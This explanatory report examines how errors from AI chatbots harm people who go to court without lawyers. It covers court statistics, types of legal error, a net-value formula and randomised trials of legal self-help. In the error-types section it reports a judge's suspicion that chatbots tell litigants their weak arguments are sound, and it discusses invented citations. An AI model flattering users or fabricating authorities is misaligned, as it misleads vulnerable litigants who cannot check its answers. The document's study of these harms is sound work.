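# Unreliable AI assistance and the users least able to check it: evidence from people in court without lawyers

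## People in court without lawyers and the AI tools they use

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to text with text that is sometimes wrong. The harm an error does depends a good deal on who reads it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a point of law will catch many of its errors and can check other sources, while someone with no legal training and nobody else to ask may catch few. If untrained people also rely on chatbots the most, AI errors will do the most harm to those least able to notice them.

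In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that people who go to court without a lawyer ask the questions most likely to draw a wrong answer from a model and are also the least equipped to spot it. They ran a small experiment on how well models answer messier questions, but they inferred from users' lack of training that users would miss the errors. The inference is reasonable, but untrained people can sometimes check an answer with a court clerk, a friend or a second website, and evidence is needed to establish how well those checks work.

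Courts are a good place to study how unreliable AI assistance affects the people least able to check it. Many people there have no expert to turn to, and they can lose a home, part of a wage or time with a child because a form arrived late. Courts also keep public records, so researchers can read what people filed and see how the judge responded. But nobody can tell for certain from a filing whether its author used AI, so judges' observations on the subject are "necessarily impressionistic", as Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, told Mach (2026) in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*.

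### Who goes to court without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant is a party to a court case who has no lawyer. American sources use the term "pro se", and British sources use "litigant in person". US state courts handle most of the country's civil cases, and about three-quarters of the twenty million cases filed there each year involve at least one self-represented litigant, according to Lou and Shin. This old estimate comes from a National Center for State Courts study of more than 900,000 cases from 2012 and 2013. The party without a lawyer was usually the defendant, according to *Nat’l Center for State Courts* (2015) by the NCCRC, a group that campaigns for a right to counsel.

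Colorado has much newer figures. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed from July 2025 to June 2026, except those in Denver's county court. In the other county courts, where civil cases are mostly debt collection, along with evictions, restraining orders and name changes, 96% of the people responding to a case had no lawyer, compared with 17% of those who filed one. In family cases, about three-quarters of the parties on each side had no lawyer, and in 68% of cases nobody had one. These figures are from late July 2026, so some people whose cases began in June will have hired a lawyer since.

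The risks of using AI without a lawyer differ between a debt case in which only the collector has a lawyer and a family case in which neither parent has one. The collector's lawyer may well spot an error that the defendant missed, and has a strong incentive to exploit it. When both parents represent themselves, the judge may be the only person in court who could notice an error.

Self-representation is less common in the federal courts, where self-represented litigants accounted for 89,971 of the 303,563 civil cases filed in the year to September 2025, or 30%, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*. Prisoners filed more than half of those cases. Without prisoner petitions, the share is 17%, though the number of these non-prisoner self-represented cases rose by about a third in a year in U.S. Courts data, excluding one Florida district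 that distorted the 2024 total. Self-represented people also brought half of all federal appeals in the same year, 20,878 out of 41,824, according to U.S. Courts.

In England and Wales, too, the party who sues is more likely to have a lawyer. Among county court claims that defendants contested in the last quarter of 2025, both sides had a lawyer in 39%, only the claimant in 41%, and only the defendant in 3%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). In private family cases, which are mostly disputes between parents over children, neither side had a lawyer in 47% of cases in 2025, according to the ministry's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026). In Canada, at least one respondent was self-represented and no respondent ever had a lawyer in 65% of family cases, according to Statistics Canada's *Family law cases in civil courts, 2024/2025* (2026).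 The matching figure for the people who brought the cases was 33%. Only four provinces supplied this information, and the information on respondents covered only 41% of those provinces' cases.

Most people who go to court without a lawyer do so because they cannot pay for one. The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes but not to people in civil court, and many Americans do not know this, according to Legal Services Corporation's *More than Half of Americans Mistakenly Think They Have a Right to an Attorney in All Civil Cases* (2024). The Corporation is the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. In 2026 a family of four with an income of up to $41,250 qualified for the services it funds, according to its *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans’ unmet civil legal needs* (2026). The organisations it funds have too little money and staff, and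 turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. In the Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), 46% of low-income Americans who had not sought legal help for a problem gave cost as a reason. In England and Wales, a 2012 Act of Parliament removed most private family cases, and many housing and welfare cases, from legal aid (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, *Credible, Not Always Correct*, 2026).

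Owens and colleagues point out that AI systems built for legal work remain largely restricted to legal professionals, which leaves the public with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Mach reports that just over half of the people answering a Canadian support group's intake survey had used AI on their case. For many of them the realistic alternative was no help at all, so even if they suffer more from AI errors than a lawyer would, they may still be better off with a chatbot than without one.

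### Where a civil case can go wrong

A civil case begins when one party files a document setting out what the other did and what the court should order. In the United States this document is called the complaint, and the person who files it is the plaintiff (claimant in England). A plaintiff without a lawyer can lose at this stage. Most claims have a time limit, and one filed a day late will usually fail, however strong it is. The complaint also has to state facts that, if true, would add up to a legal wrong. If it leaves out one required fact, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case without hearing evidence, even if the complaint gives a long and sincere account of unfair treatment. The plaintiff must then deliver the papers to the defendant as the rules require, within 90 days in federal court.

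The defendant must then respond. In an English money claim, the defendant can pay, defend the claim, or admit all or part of the debt, as the Ministry of Justice explains. A defendant who does not respond risks losing automatically, which is called a default judgment. Default judgments made up 93% of the 1.2 million county court judgments in England and Wales in 2025, by the ministry's count, and 94% of the 368,000 in April to June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Many of those defendants presumably owed the money, but the statistics do not separate them from the ones who had a defence and never used it.

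People who are sued can have very little time to respond. A defendant in federal court generally has 21 days. A tenant facing eviction in Florida has five working days, and in that time must also deposit the rent owed with the court or ask the judge to decide how much is owed. A tenant who does neither loses every defence except having already paid.

A defendant who responds to a lawsuit on time can still lose by leaving out a defence. American courts expect defendants to raise certain defences at the outset, including that the time limit for suing has run out. Judges do not normally raise this defence for them. If a defendant's response addresses only the amount of a debt and not its age, the collector can therefore win even when the debt is too old to enforce.

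Between the response and any trial, the parties exchange evidence and ask the judge for rulings. Lawyers use procedures at this stage that a layperson may not recognise as dangerous. One is a list of statements called requests for admission. Under the federal rules, a party who does not answer within 30 days has admitted everything on the list. Another is the motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the parties have no real dispute about the facts. The other side needs sworn statements or documents to defeat it, and a letter to the judge retelling the story does not count as evidence.

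Few cases reach trial. According to the Ministry of Justice, county courts in England and Wales received 1.94 million claims in 2025 and held 54,000 trials. Many of the other cases end in default or settlement, and settling has its own risks. A tenant may sign a payment plan that lets the landlord evict them immediately after one late instalment, or may reject a fair offer because they overestimate their case. In an ordinary US federal civil case, the loser has 30 days after judgment to appeal. Judges often read filings from self-represented people generously, but they expect those people to meet the same deadlines and follow the same procedures as lawyers.

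### Kinds of error and what it takes to catch them

A chatbot can help or do harm at each of these steps. Steven Hinkley, a judge of the Alberta Court of Justice, told Mach that reading papers from self-represented people used to be one job and is now two. Besides following the argument, the judge has to check whether the cited authorities exist, whether they support the point, and whether they mean what the person thinks they mean. Each check is harder than the last, and some AI errors would pass all three. A layperson can do only the easier checks.

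The easiest error to check is a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a court decision or law that does not exist, or a quotation that the source does not contain. A chatbot might supply a case name, court, year and page number for a decision that no court made. A user can look up a case in a few minutes with almost no legal knowledge, because free databases hold millions of judgments (CourtListener in the United States, CanLII in Canada, Find Case Law in England). But the user has to know that chatbots invent cases. Free databases also have gaps, so a beginner who finds nothing may not know whether the case is fake or the search was bad. An invented quotation in a real case takes longer to find, because a search for the case name will find a real decision.

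A chatbot can also misdescribe a real case. Suppose it tells a tenant that a court held no rent is due while the heating is broken, when the court only reduced the rent. To find the mistake, the tenant has to read the judgment and distinguish the court's decision from the losing side's argument, which judges often set out at length before rejecting it.

A law can also be real and correctly described but out of date. For example, a tenant might read that the federal pandemic ban on evictions still applies, although the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021. Checking the original source would not reveal the error, because its text has not changed. Lawyers check for later changes using citators, which are databases that track how later court decisions and legislation affect a decision or statute, but the best-known ones charge for access.

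The wrong-jurisdiction error is similar, because the tool gives a real law that applies somewhere else. Creditors have four years to sue on a written contract in California and ten in Illinois. A Californian who gets the Illinois answer may conclude that a six-year-old debt is still enforceable and drop a defence that would have won. Looking up the ten-year rule would only confirm that it exists. To catch the error, the user has to know that the limit varies by state and work out which state's law governs the contract.

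A draft that overlooks a deadline or defence may contain no false statements. For example, a chatbot could write an accurate reply to a debt claim that disputes the interest but never raises the age of the debt as a defence. The user could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the user would need to know what the reply should include, which a good court form sometimes lists and a lawyer knows from experience.

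Bad strategy is even harder to check, because often no document contains the right answer. For example, a chatbot might encourage a borrower to refuse a workable payment plan and fight over a debt the borrower plainly owes. To recognize this as poor advice, the borrower needs a sense of how judges treat such arguments and what the other side will probably accept. Hinkley has found self-represented people harder to talk out of bad arguments since chatbots spread, and suspects that the chatbots are telling them their arguments are sound. This is one judge's impression and a guess at its cause, but people who are told their arguments are sound would have little wish to look for errors in them.

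The look of a filing used to give some warning of problems in its content. Hinkley, who remembers handwritten papers and text plainly copied from the internet, says that "the format gap has closed" but that people understand their cases no better than before. Paquette likewise sees clearer and better organised filings, which help litigants and judges, but also more fake citations and irrelevant authorities. A professional layout may be the only sign of quality that a user with no legal training can recognise, and it is now a poor guide to whether the law is right.

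Published decisions will contain many of the errors that are easiest to check and few of those a layperson is least likely to catch. A judge who looks up an invented case can name it in a ruling, where researchers will find it. But the record usually won't show that a litigant missed a defence or should have accepted a settlement offer.

### Legal information and legal advice

Lawyers and court staff distinguish legal information from legal advice. Information describes the law or procedure that applies to everyone, such as how many days a defendant has to respond, which form to use, or what a default judgment is. Advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what that person should do. A court clerk can hand over the form for answering a complaint but will decline to say which defences to put in it. In most of the United States, it is illegal to give the public such advice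 without a licence. But in England anyone may give legal advice, and only certain kinds of work, such as conducting a case in court on someone's behalf, require authorisation.

A chatbot moves from legal information to legal advice within a single conversation. A user asks how long tenants have to respond to an eviction claim, then describes the landlord, the unpaid rent and the broken boiler and asks what to do. The chatbot answers both questions in the same tone, but the second answer is harder to check. A Florida tenant can compare the five-day limit with the state's statute, but whether to spend those days raising money for the rent or asking the judge to set a lower amount depends on the tenant's money, evidence and landlord.

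Clients cannot judge a lawyer's advice for themselves, so the profession uses licensing to control who may give it, and clients can seek damages when it is negligent. Owens and colleagues observe that in a regulated relationship, whoever produces the advice is also responsible for its soundness. They argue that when the advice comes from a chatbot, the user has to both make the decision and bear the risk.

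## How to work out who is harmed by AI errors

To find out whether a chatbot leaves someone better off despite its errors, the losses and gains have to go on one scale, and a short formula can do that. For a single use of AI, such as one question or one draft:

net value = (1 − e)g − e(1 − d)L − k

The error rate, e, is the chance that the output is wrong. The user's verification ability, d, is the chance that they notice an error before acting on it, and L is the harm to them from an unnoticed error. The benefit of a right answer over whatever the user would otherwise have done is g, and the burden of checking is k. A person's total gain or loss is the net effect of one use multiplied by the number of times they use AI.

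The loss from errors is e(1 − d)L. Everyone who uses an imperfect tool and sometimes misses its mistakes incurs this loss, but a user suffers net harm only if the whole result is below zero. The formula understates harm because it assumes that a noticed error causes no loss beyond the checking. Someone who discovers on the last day that a citation is fake may have no time to replace it.

Risk analysts have long described failure by how often it happens (e), how severe it is (L) and how likely someone is to catch it (d). In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) concludes that there is no adequate evidence on these three quantities for legal AI.

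### A lawyer and a litigant

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The unit for gains and losses could be a hundred dollars or a day's work.

| | Lawyer | Self-represented litigant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of noticing an error (d) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Loss from an unnoticed error (L) | 10 | 20 |
| Gain from a right answer (g) | 1 | 6 |
| Cost of checking (k) | 0.3 | 0 |
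| Loss from errors, e(1 − d)L | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Net value | +0.5 | +1.6 |

The lawyer could do the work without AI, so a right answer only saves some time. The litigant asks messier questions, gets more wrong answers and has more to lose from each one. Like most of the Reddit users whose accounts Owens and colleagues studied, the litigant does not check the answers. The litigant therefore notices only errors that are obvious at a glance.

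The litigant loses 32 times as much to errors as the lawyer does but still gains about three times as much overall, because right answers are worth 4.8 to the litigant (0.8 × 6) and 0.9 to the lawyer. The litigant would be worse off with AI if g were below 4 and nothing else changed, or if g stayed at 6 and the error rate rose above about 27%.

Whether a chatbot harms a litigant depends largely on what they would have done without it. *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, recommends comparing AI with the best person actually able to help at that moment, and points out that many people have nobody. Others could turn to a legal aid clinic or a patient court clerk. The better the alternative, the weaker the case for AI, because the litigant gains less from a right answer and loses more from a wrong one.

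The same reasoning applies to L. Two people can receive equally bad drafts, and only one of them end up worse off than they would have been without the AI. A defendant who would otherwise have ignored the lawsuit would have lost by default, so a flawed reply may do them little harm. Someone who sues only because a chatbot encouraged them can lose a filing fee and months of effort.

Loss from errors and net value also call for different responses. A negative net value is a reason to steer the user away from the tool. A large loss from errors is a reason to improve the tool for that user, even if the user gains overall. In the example, cutting the error rate by five percentage points would be worth 0.1 to the lawyer and 1.1 to the litigant, so a developer who tested the improvement only on lawyers would miss most of its value.

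### Why averages mislead

Suppose that lawyers and litigants use a chatbot in equal numbers. The average error rate is 0.15 and the average chance of missing an error is 0.45. Multiplying the two suggests that users miss an error in 6.75% of uses. But the lawyer's true rate is 1% and the litigant's is 16%, which average 8.5%. The two averages understate the problem because the person who gets more wrong answers also misses more of them. Statisticians call the difference, 0.0175 here, the covariance of the two quantities:

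average unnoticed-error rate = average e × average (1 − d) + covariance

The gap widens if the people at greatest risk also use AI more. If each litigant used the chatbot three times as often as each lawyer, users would miss an error in about 12% of uses.

Engineers met this problem when studying software that helps doctors look for cancer in breast X-rays. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) showed in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* that even if the software and the doctor examine an X-ray separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their two failure rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the software tends to miss the cancers that doctors also find hard to see, and the software then protects patients less than its overall accuracy suggests.

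The covariance between the chatbot making an error and the user missing it runs across cases, not people, so it matters even for a single litigant. A litigant might catch most invented citations but almost no missing defences. If the chatbot omitted defences more often than it invented citations, the litigant's average success across the two types of error would overstate the share of errors they caught.

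An average can also hide harm to some users if the tool helps others. In a trial of one such X-ray aid, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without it, and the aid had no significant effect on average. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the data and found that, with the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The exact figures deserve little weight, because six readers are very few and the researchers grouped the readers after seeing the results. But the aid seems to have helped the weaker readers, which suggests that the least skilled users do not always fare worst.

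### When checking costs more than AI saves

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI is often worth very little to lawyers. They are responsible for the accuracy of what they give a court, so they have to check everything AI produces, which takes up the time it saves them in drafting. In the formula, k, the effort of checking, grows until it cancels the gain. For the lawyer in the example, this happens when k is 0.8 instead of 0.3.

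The lawyer would still lose by using AI without the checks. If d and k both fell to zero, unnoticed errors would cause a loss of 1 per use and the net value would be −0.1. Real lawyers face similar incentives. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), they check AI-generated briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and a damaged reputation would be worse for them than the effort of checking.

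Whether checking takes up all the time AI saves is an empirical question, and Yuvaraj's shorter piece, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls the paradox a hypothesis. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example in which AI does ten hours of legal research at once, but the lawyer might then need eight hours or more to check its 25 citations. These figures are guesses. In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that Yuvaraj has not measured how long checking takes, and that lawyers already routinely check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. A reader replied that textbooks do not cite invented cases, and that confirming a case does not exist can take a while.

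The closest figures come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts that claim with the results once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Including the expert's time, GPT-5, a 2025 model, sped up the work by a factor of only 1.12 to 1.39.

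The paradox does not apply to people with no other help. Yuvaraj compares using AI with doing the same work by hand, which a lawyer can return to without loss if checking the AI takes too long. A litigant without a lawyer may have no other way to do the work. For that person, a right answer might mean raising a defence that would otherwise never have come up, which is worth far more than a few saved hours.

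Errors also affect litigants differently. The lawyer in the example spends 0.3 on checking and loses 0.1 to the errors that get through, while the litigant spends nothing on checking and loses 3.2. A legal duty to check does not remove this difference. Since June 2026, judges in New York have been able to adopt a rule requiring everyone who files AI-assisted papers, with or without a lawyer, to review them carefully and make sure they contain no invented material. But omissions would still get through, because finding one means redoing the AI's work, as Williams points out, and a litigant who could do that would have needed the chatbot much less.

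It can even be reasonable for a litigant not to check. Lijo calculates the error rate above which checking is worthwhile by dividing the average time needed to find an error by the difference between the loss if it goes unnoticed and the time needed to repair it. If a user needs five minutes to find an error and ten to repair it, and would lose 600 minutes if it went unnoticed, checking is worthwhile once the tool is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. For a layperson who needs five hours to find the same error, the threshold is about 51%. If the loss from an unnoticed error is ten times as large, the layperson's threshold falls to about 5%, so a tenant who might lose a home should still check a tool that is wrong one time in five. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts the same problem for AI agents in general, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost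 of checking it, and people will skip checks that are possible but not worth the expense.

Choosing when to use AI and how hard to check it only protects users who know roughly how often it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who makes both choices. AI can never leave that worker worse off by their own standards, because they can always decline to use it. A litigant who believes a chatbot is nearly always right has no such protection. Lijo tested the effect of false confidence on AI reviewers that checked AI-written business briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but a user who starts with too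 much trust has little reason to look for the errors that would lower it.

### Costs to opponents and courts

The formula counts only the user's gains and losses. If each use by the litigant in the example also created extra work for the opponent and the court, counted as a combined loss of 2, the total would fall from +1.6 to −0.4. The litigant would still gain 1.6 and so have reason to continue. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, described this as a general feature of litigation, in which people deciding whether to sue do not consider the legal costs they impose on others. Huang and colleagues reach a similar result for employers, who can lose from a worker's use of AI even though the worker gains.

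*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026), written from a Minneapolis firm that defends lawsuits, describes complaints getting longer and motions multiplying. This is one account from the defense side, but volume alone adds work. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that people representing themselves accounted for about 17% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-running average of 11%. Opponents can also use AI, and a report discussed on a Lawfare podcast lists this kind of arms race as one reason AI may not make legal services much cheaper.

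Some of these costs are a normal part of a working court system. A landlord who has to prove a claim, instead of winning by default, spends more on lawyers, and the law is meant to work that way. Shavell notes that litigants also overlook social benefits of their lawsuits, such as deterring others from breaking the law. Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't show who was harmed, either. If a chatbot misses the defence that a debt is too old to enforce, and the debtor pays it, the collector gains what the debtor loses. The sum is zero, but the error has still cost the debtor money that the law would have protected.

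### Evidence for each term

Researchers have studied the error rate most. Williams finds that existing studies cover particular tools at single points in time, with methods too different to compare. To produce a figure useful to litigants, researchers would have to pose questions in litigants' own words and have lawyers check the answers for omissions as well as false statements, grading each task and jurisdiction separately. They would also have to repeat the tests as the tools and the law changed.

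Measuring how well people can verify AI answers requires experiments in which researchers plant known errors in chatbot answers, let people use whatever sources they would use at home, and record which errors they catch and how long they spend checking. Asking people whether they check is not enough, since someone can check an answer and still miss the mistake. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

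To estimate the loss from an unnoticed error, researchers would have to follow cases to the end, including those that settle, and ask lawyers what would probably have happened without the error. Researchers could use chat logs to measure how often people use AI, and could roughly estimate the burden on others from court staff time and opponents' legal bills.

A randomised trial is the best way to measure how much a chatbot improves on the help litigants already have, and researchers used such trials to test several kinds of legal help before chatbots. If some litigants get access to a chatbot and others get only the existing help, the difference in their results combines the gains from right answers with the losses from wrong ones, so it does not show how many people the chatbot harmed. Lijo re-analysed a trial by the AI evaluation group METR in which software developers completed 246 tasks,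 some with AI and some without. Because each task was done only once, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. The same eviction case also cannot be run both with and without a chatbot, so a trial in court would need to compare groups chosen in advance, such as people who have someone to ask about an answer and people who do not.

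## What legal self-help achieved before chatbots

Long before chatbots, courts and charities helped people without lawyers by giving them printed guides, standard forms and short sessions with a lawyer. A chatbot leaves people better off only if it improves on the help they would otherwise have had, which may be none. Researchers have tested some of this earlier help in randomised trials, several of them led by James Greiner, a professor at Harvard Law School.

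### Comparing people with and without lawyers

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) argue that comparing the win rates of people with and without lawyers doesn't show how much difference a lawyer makes, because the two groups also differ in other ways. One such comparison, a 2006 study of unemployment benefit appeals in Boston, found that people with representation won 19 to 24 percentage points more often.

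Suppose half of all claimants are organised and persistent and win 80% of the time, with or without help, while the other half win 50% of the time. If only the organised half find lawyers, represented people will win 30 percentage points more often, even though the lawyers didn't change any outcomes.

Lawyers also choose their clients. The US Board of Immigration Appeals credited a project that provided free lawyers with better results for immigrants, but acknowledged that the project picked the strongest cases. Judges' choices can instead make lawyers look less effective. In seven studies of juvenile courts that Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed, young people with lawyers were more likely to be locked up or taken from their homes, probably because judges made sure that those facing the most serious charges had a lawyer.

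Researchers often try to correct for such differences using facts in the case file, such as the type of dispute or the person's sex. But court files do not record how persistent people are or how clearly they explain themselves. Many studies also count only the cases that reach a hearing. In debt cases, where most defendants never respond, that would leave out nearly everyone who lost. Comparing litigants who use chatbots with those who don't would have the same problems.

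In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who is offered help. The people offered help and those not offered it are therefore alike on average, even in qualities that nobody recorded.

### Unemployment appeals

Greiner and Pattanayak ran a trial in the same Boston appeals system from 2008 to 2010. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a law office run by students under supervision, had more callers than it could represent, so the researchers chose at random who would get an offer. The Bureau offered to represent 78 people and gave the remaining 129 phone numbers for other organisations. Of those with an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the offer's effect runs from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of 16. The offer may have helped somewhat, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

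The offer slowed cases down. People with an offer waited an average of 53 days for a decision, compared with 37 days for people without one, presumably because the students needed time to prepare. The extra wait was shorter, eight to ten days, for people whom the state had initially refused, but those who went on to win received no benefits during that time.

About 39% of the people who were not offered help found someone else to represent them, and a few of those who were offered it ended up with nobody. The offer therefore raised the share of people with representation by roughly 50 percentage points. If it affected the win rate only by increasing representation, a gain of about five points in the win rate would mean that representation raised the chance of winning by about ten points for people who had it because of the offer. The uncertainty also doubles. The researchers' own estimate,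 which tries to set aside people who would have found help anyway, runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, a range they call too wide to be useful.

### Evictions

Two trials in Massachusetts compared full representation with limited help for people facing eviction. In one, legal aid lawyers offered some people full representation and referred others to a lawyer-for-the-day programme, in which a lawyer helps people at court on that day only. The trial covered 184 cases, according to *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports no statistically significant evidence that the offer of full representation affected who kept the home, what happened to unpaid rent or how much work each case made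 for the court.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reports a very different result in another Massachusetts court. ("Unbundled" means a lawyer does only part of the job.) The limited help was a session explaining the eviction process and help with filling in forms, including the tenant's answer to the landlord's claim. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer for the whole case kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got only the limited help.

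One possible reason is that an hour with a lawyer at the courthouse helps more than assistance with paperwork beforehand. There, a lawyer can read the landlord's proposed settlement and advise the tenant not to sign it. But the trials differed in other ways. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides on the two trials by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, compares how the legal aid organisations found clients, which cases they accepted and how their lawyers litigated. Lawyers who seek out tenants with a good defence and fight hard for them can change the result more than lawyers who settle most cases on ordinary terms.

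Neither trial had a group that received no help, so in the first trial both kinds of help may have been valuable, or neither may have been.

### Divorce

A trial in Philadelphia came closer to testing self-help by itself. Philadelphia VIP, a charity that matches poor people with volunteer lawyers, had more requests for help with divorces than it could meet. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021) covers 311 people who asked. The charity tried to find a lawyer for 74 of them. It referred the other 237 to self-help materials and low-cost lawyers and offered to answer their questions by phone. The self-help manual was 60 to 100 pages long, according to Proof Over Precedent's *Till Death—or an Affordable Divorce—Do Us Part*, a podcast from the researchers. People could read it in a downtown library, or online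 if they had the address of a website that was not public at first.

Three years later, 46% of the lawyer group had ended their marriages in Philadelphia, compared with 9% of the self-help group. Some people filed in other Pennsylvania counties, where a judge could dismiss the case for being in the wrong place. With six of those counties included, the figures were 50% and 25%, according to the trial's first full write-up, *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018).

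Even the 25% overstates what self-help achieved, because it includes people who found a lawyer elsewhere and people whose spouse filed for the divorce. Only 12 of the 237 got divorced in any other way, and only one of them was in Philadelphia. Degnan and colleagues estimate that, across all the counties, actually having a lawyer raised the chance of a divorce by 64 percentage points. The range around that estimate is wide, from 27 to 90 points, but even 27 points is a large effect.

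These cases were about as simple as lawsuits get. Pennsylvania handles child custody, financial support and domestic violence in separate proceedings, and most of the participants had little to divide. More than 80% of the people in the lawyer group who got divorced did so without any financial order or agreement. The obstacles were procedural. Greiner and colleagues found compulsory waiting periods, short opening hours at important offices, and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or a typewriter.

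The self-help materials added to the difficulty. In a 2018 opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the researchers wrote that most of the steps came from state law but that self-help materials "imposed" others. Greiner made the same point in Harvard Law School's *Too Poor to Divorce*. Someone who followed the instructions may have done work that the law did not require. A chatbot trained on such materials, or given them as input, could repeat those instructions.

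### Why the results differ

The unemployment and divorce trials produced very different results on the same question, and much of the difference probably comes from how much the court did for people without lawyers. In the unemployment hearings that Greiner and Pattanayak watched, an official had already collected the documents. The judge explained the purpose of the hearing, asked the first questions and let each side add to its story. A claimant had to turn up, answer truthfully and bring any witnesses. In the divorce cases, the person seeking the divorce had to start the case, know what each later step was and take it.

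The divorce trial also shows that a legally simple case can be very hard to complete. None of the participants needed a subtle argument, but one could have earned a perfect score on an exam in Pennsylvania family law and still not known which office was open on a Thursday afternoon or where to find a typewriter.

The people who sought help also differed. The Harvard students helped people who had found the Bureau's number and phoned it, and who may already have been unusually capable or had strong cases. Among callers who were not offered help and were appealing a refusal of benefits, 65% won, compared with 47% of claimants appealing refusals across Massachusetts. The comparison is rough because the statewide figure covers more offices and a wider range of disputes, but Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the Bureau mostly reached people whose results it could not change much. Philadelphia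 VIP took most of its clients by referral, and only after they had exhausted every other source of free help, so they had fewer alternatives when the charity could not find them a lawyer.

It is hard to tell in advance who will cope without a lawyer. In Greiner and Pattanayak's trial, education had little or no value in predicting this, although they had hoped it would help. The trial was small, and a larger one might find a link. Still, a court or company that used schooling to decide who needed extra help could easily miss many who needed it.

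In the formula for the net value of AI, these differences mainly affect g, how much a right answer improves on the alternative. Where a judge gathers the facts and most people already win, good advice from a chatbot adds little, and bad advice could harm a case that was going well. Someone in the Philadelphia self-help group had about a one in twenty chance of getting divorced without a lawyer and without their spouse filing. A tool that got even a third of such people through the process would be a great improvement, even if it made a fair number of errors.

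### Completing a document and getting a result

Most of the failures in Philadelphia came before anything was filed with the court. Eighteen months into the trial, 204 of the 237 people in the self-help group had no divorce case on file in the city. Some of the 33 who did have a case failed to complete it.

A program that wrote a flawless divorce complaint in ten minutes would have removed only one obstacle. The user would still have had to print the complaint, pay the fee or apply to have it waived, and file it in the right place. They would then have had to deliver the papers to their spouse, wait out the period the law requires (90 days when both spouses consent) and file more forms. A user who didn't complete all these steps would have remained married.

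Tenants in the 2013 eviction trial had help with their forms and could file a proper answer with the court, yet those without full legal representation were still about half as likely to keep their homes as those who had it. After the answer, the case moves on to negotiations, evidence and a hearing, and a form cannot help a tenant respond to what the landlord's lawyer does next.

The number of forms a tool helps people complete is a poor measure of its benefit. The measure is popular partly because a website can count completed forms automatically, whereas finding out how a case ended means searching court records months later. Courts can misjudge their own accessibility in a similar way. Degnan and colleagues point out that a court full of self-represented people, even successful ones, may look accessible while many others never manage to file. To find those people, researchers have to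 start with people who wanted a divorce, as the Philadelphia trial did, rather than only those who filed for one.

The same caution applies to AI-written claims, because a better claim helps only people who file it and can then pursue the case. An error also does less harm in a document that nobody files. If many users give up partway, both the gains and the losses from AI will therefore be smaller than a test of the documents alone would suggest.

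### Why people do not use correct information

The Philadelphia manual made the divorce procedure available to anyone who could get to the library, but almost nobody completed a divorce with it alone. In *Self-Help, Reimagined*, Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica (2017) argue that the design of most legal self-help leads to this kind of failure. They fault its designers for concentrating on teaching people formal law and for treating the job as finished once the materials are available. They accept that there will never be enough lawyers for everyone who needs one, so they aim to make self-help work.

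They argue that the materials fail to address psychological and cognitive barriers that stop people from using what they read. Fear is one of the most basic. Someone who expects to be humiliated in court, or who wrongly thinks they can be jailed for owing money, may leave the court's letter unopened. They then never look for an explanation of how to answer the lawsuit, so even an accurate one doesn't help them.

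Shame keeps people from asking for help. A tenant who is embarrassed about falling behind on the rent may not want to discuss it with a friend, an employer or a clerk at a public counter, who are among the people who could point out bad advice. A chatbot may have an advantage because typing a question in private is less exposing than asking it aloud. But a tenant who asks only the chatbot is less likely to catch a mistake, because nobody else will see the answer.

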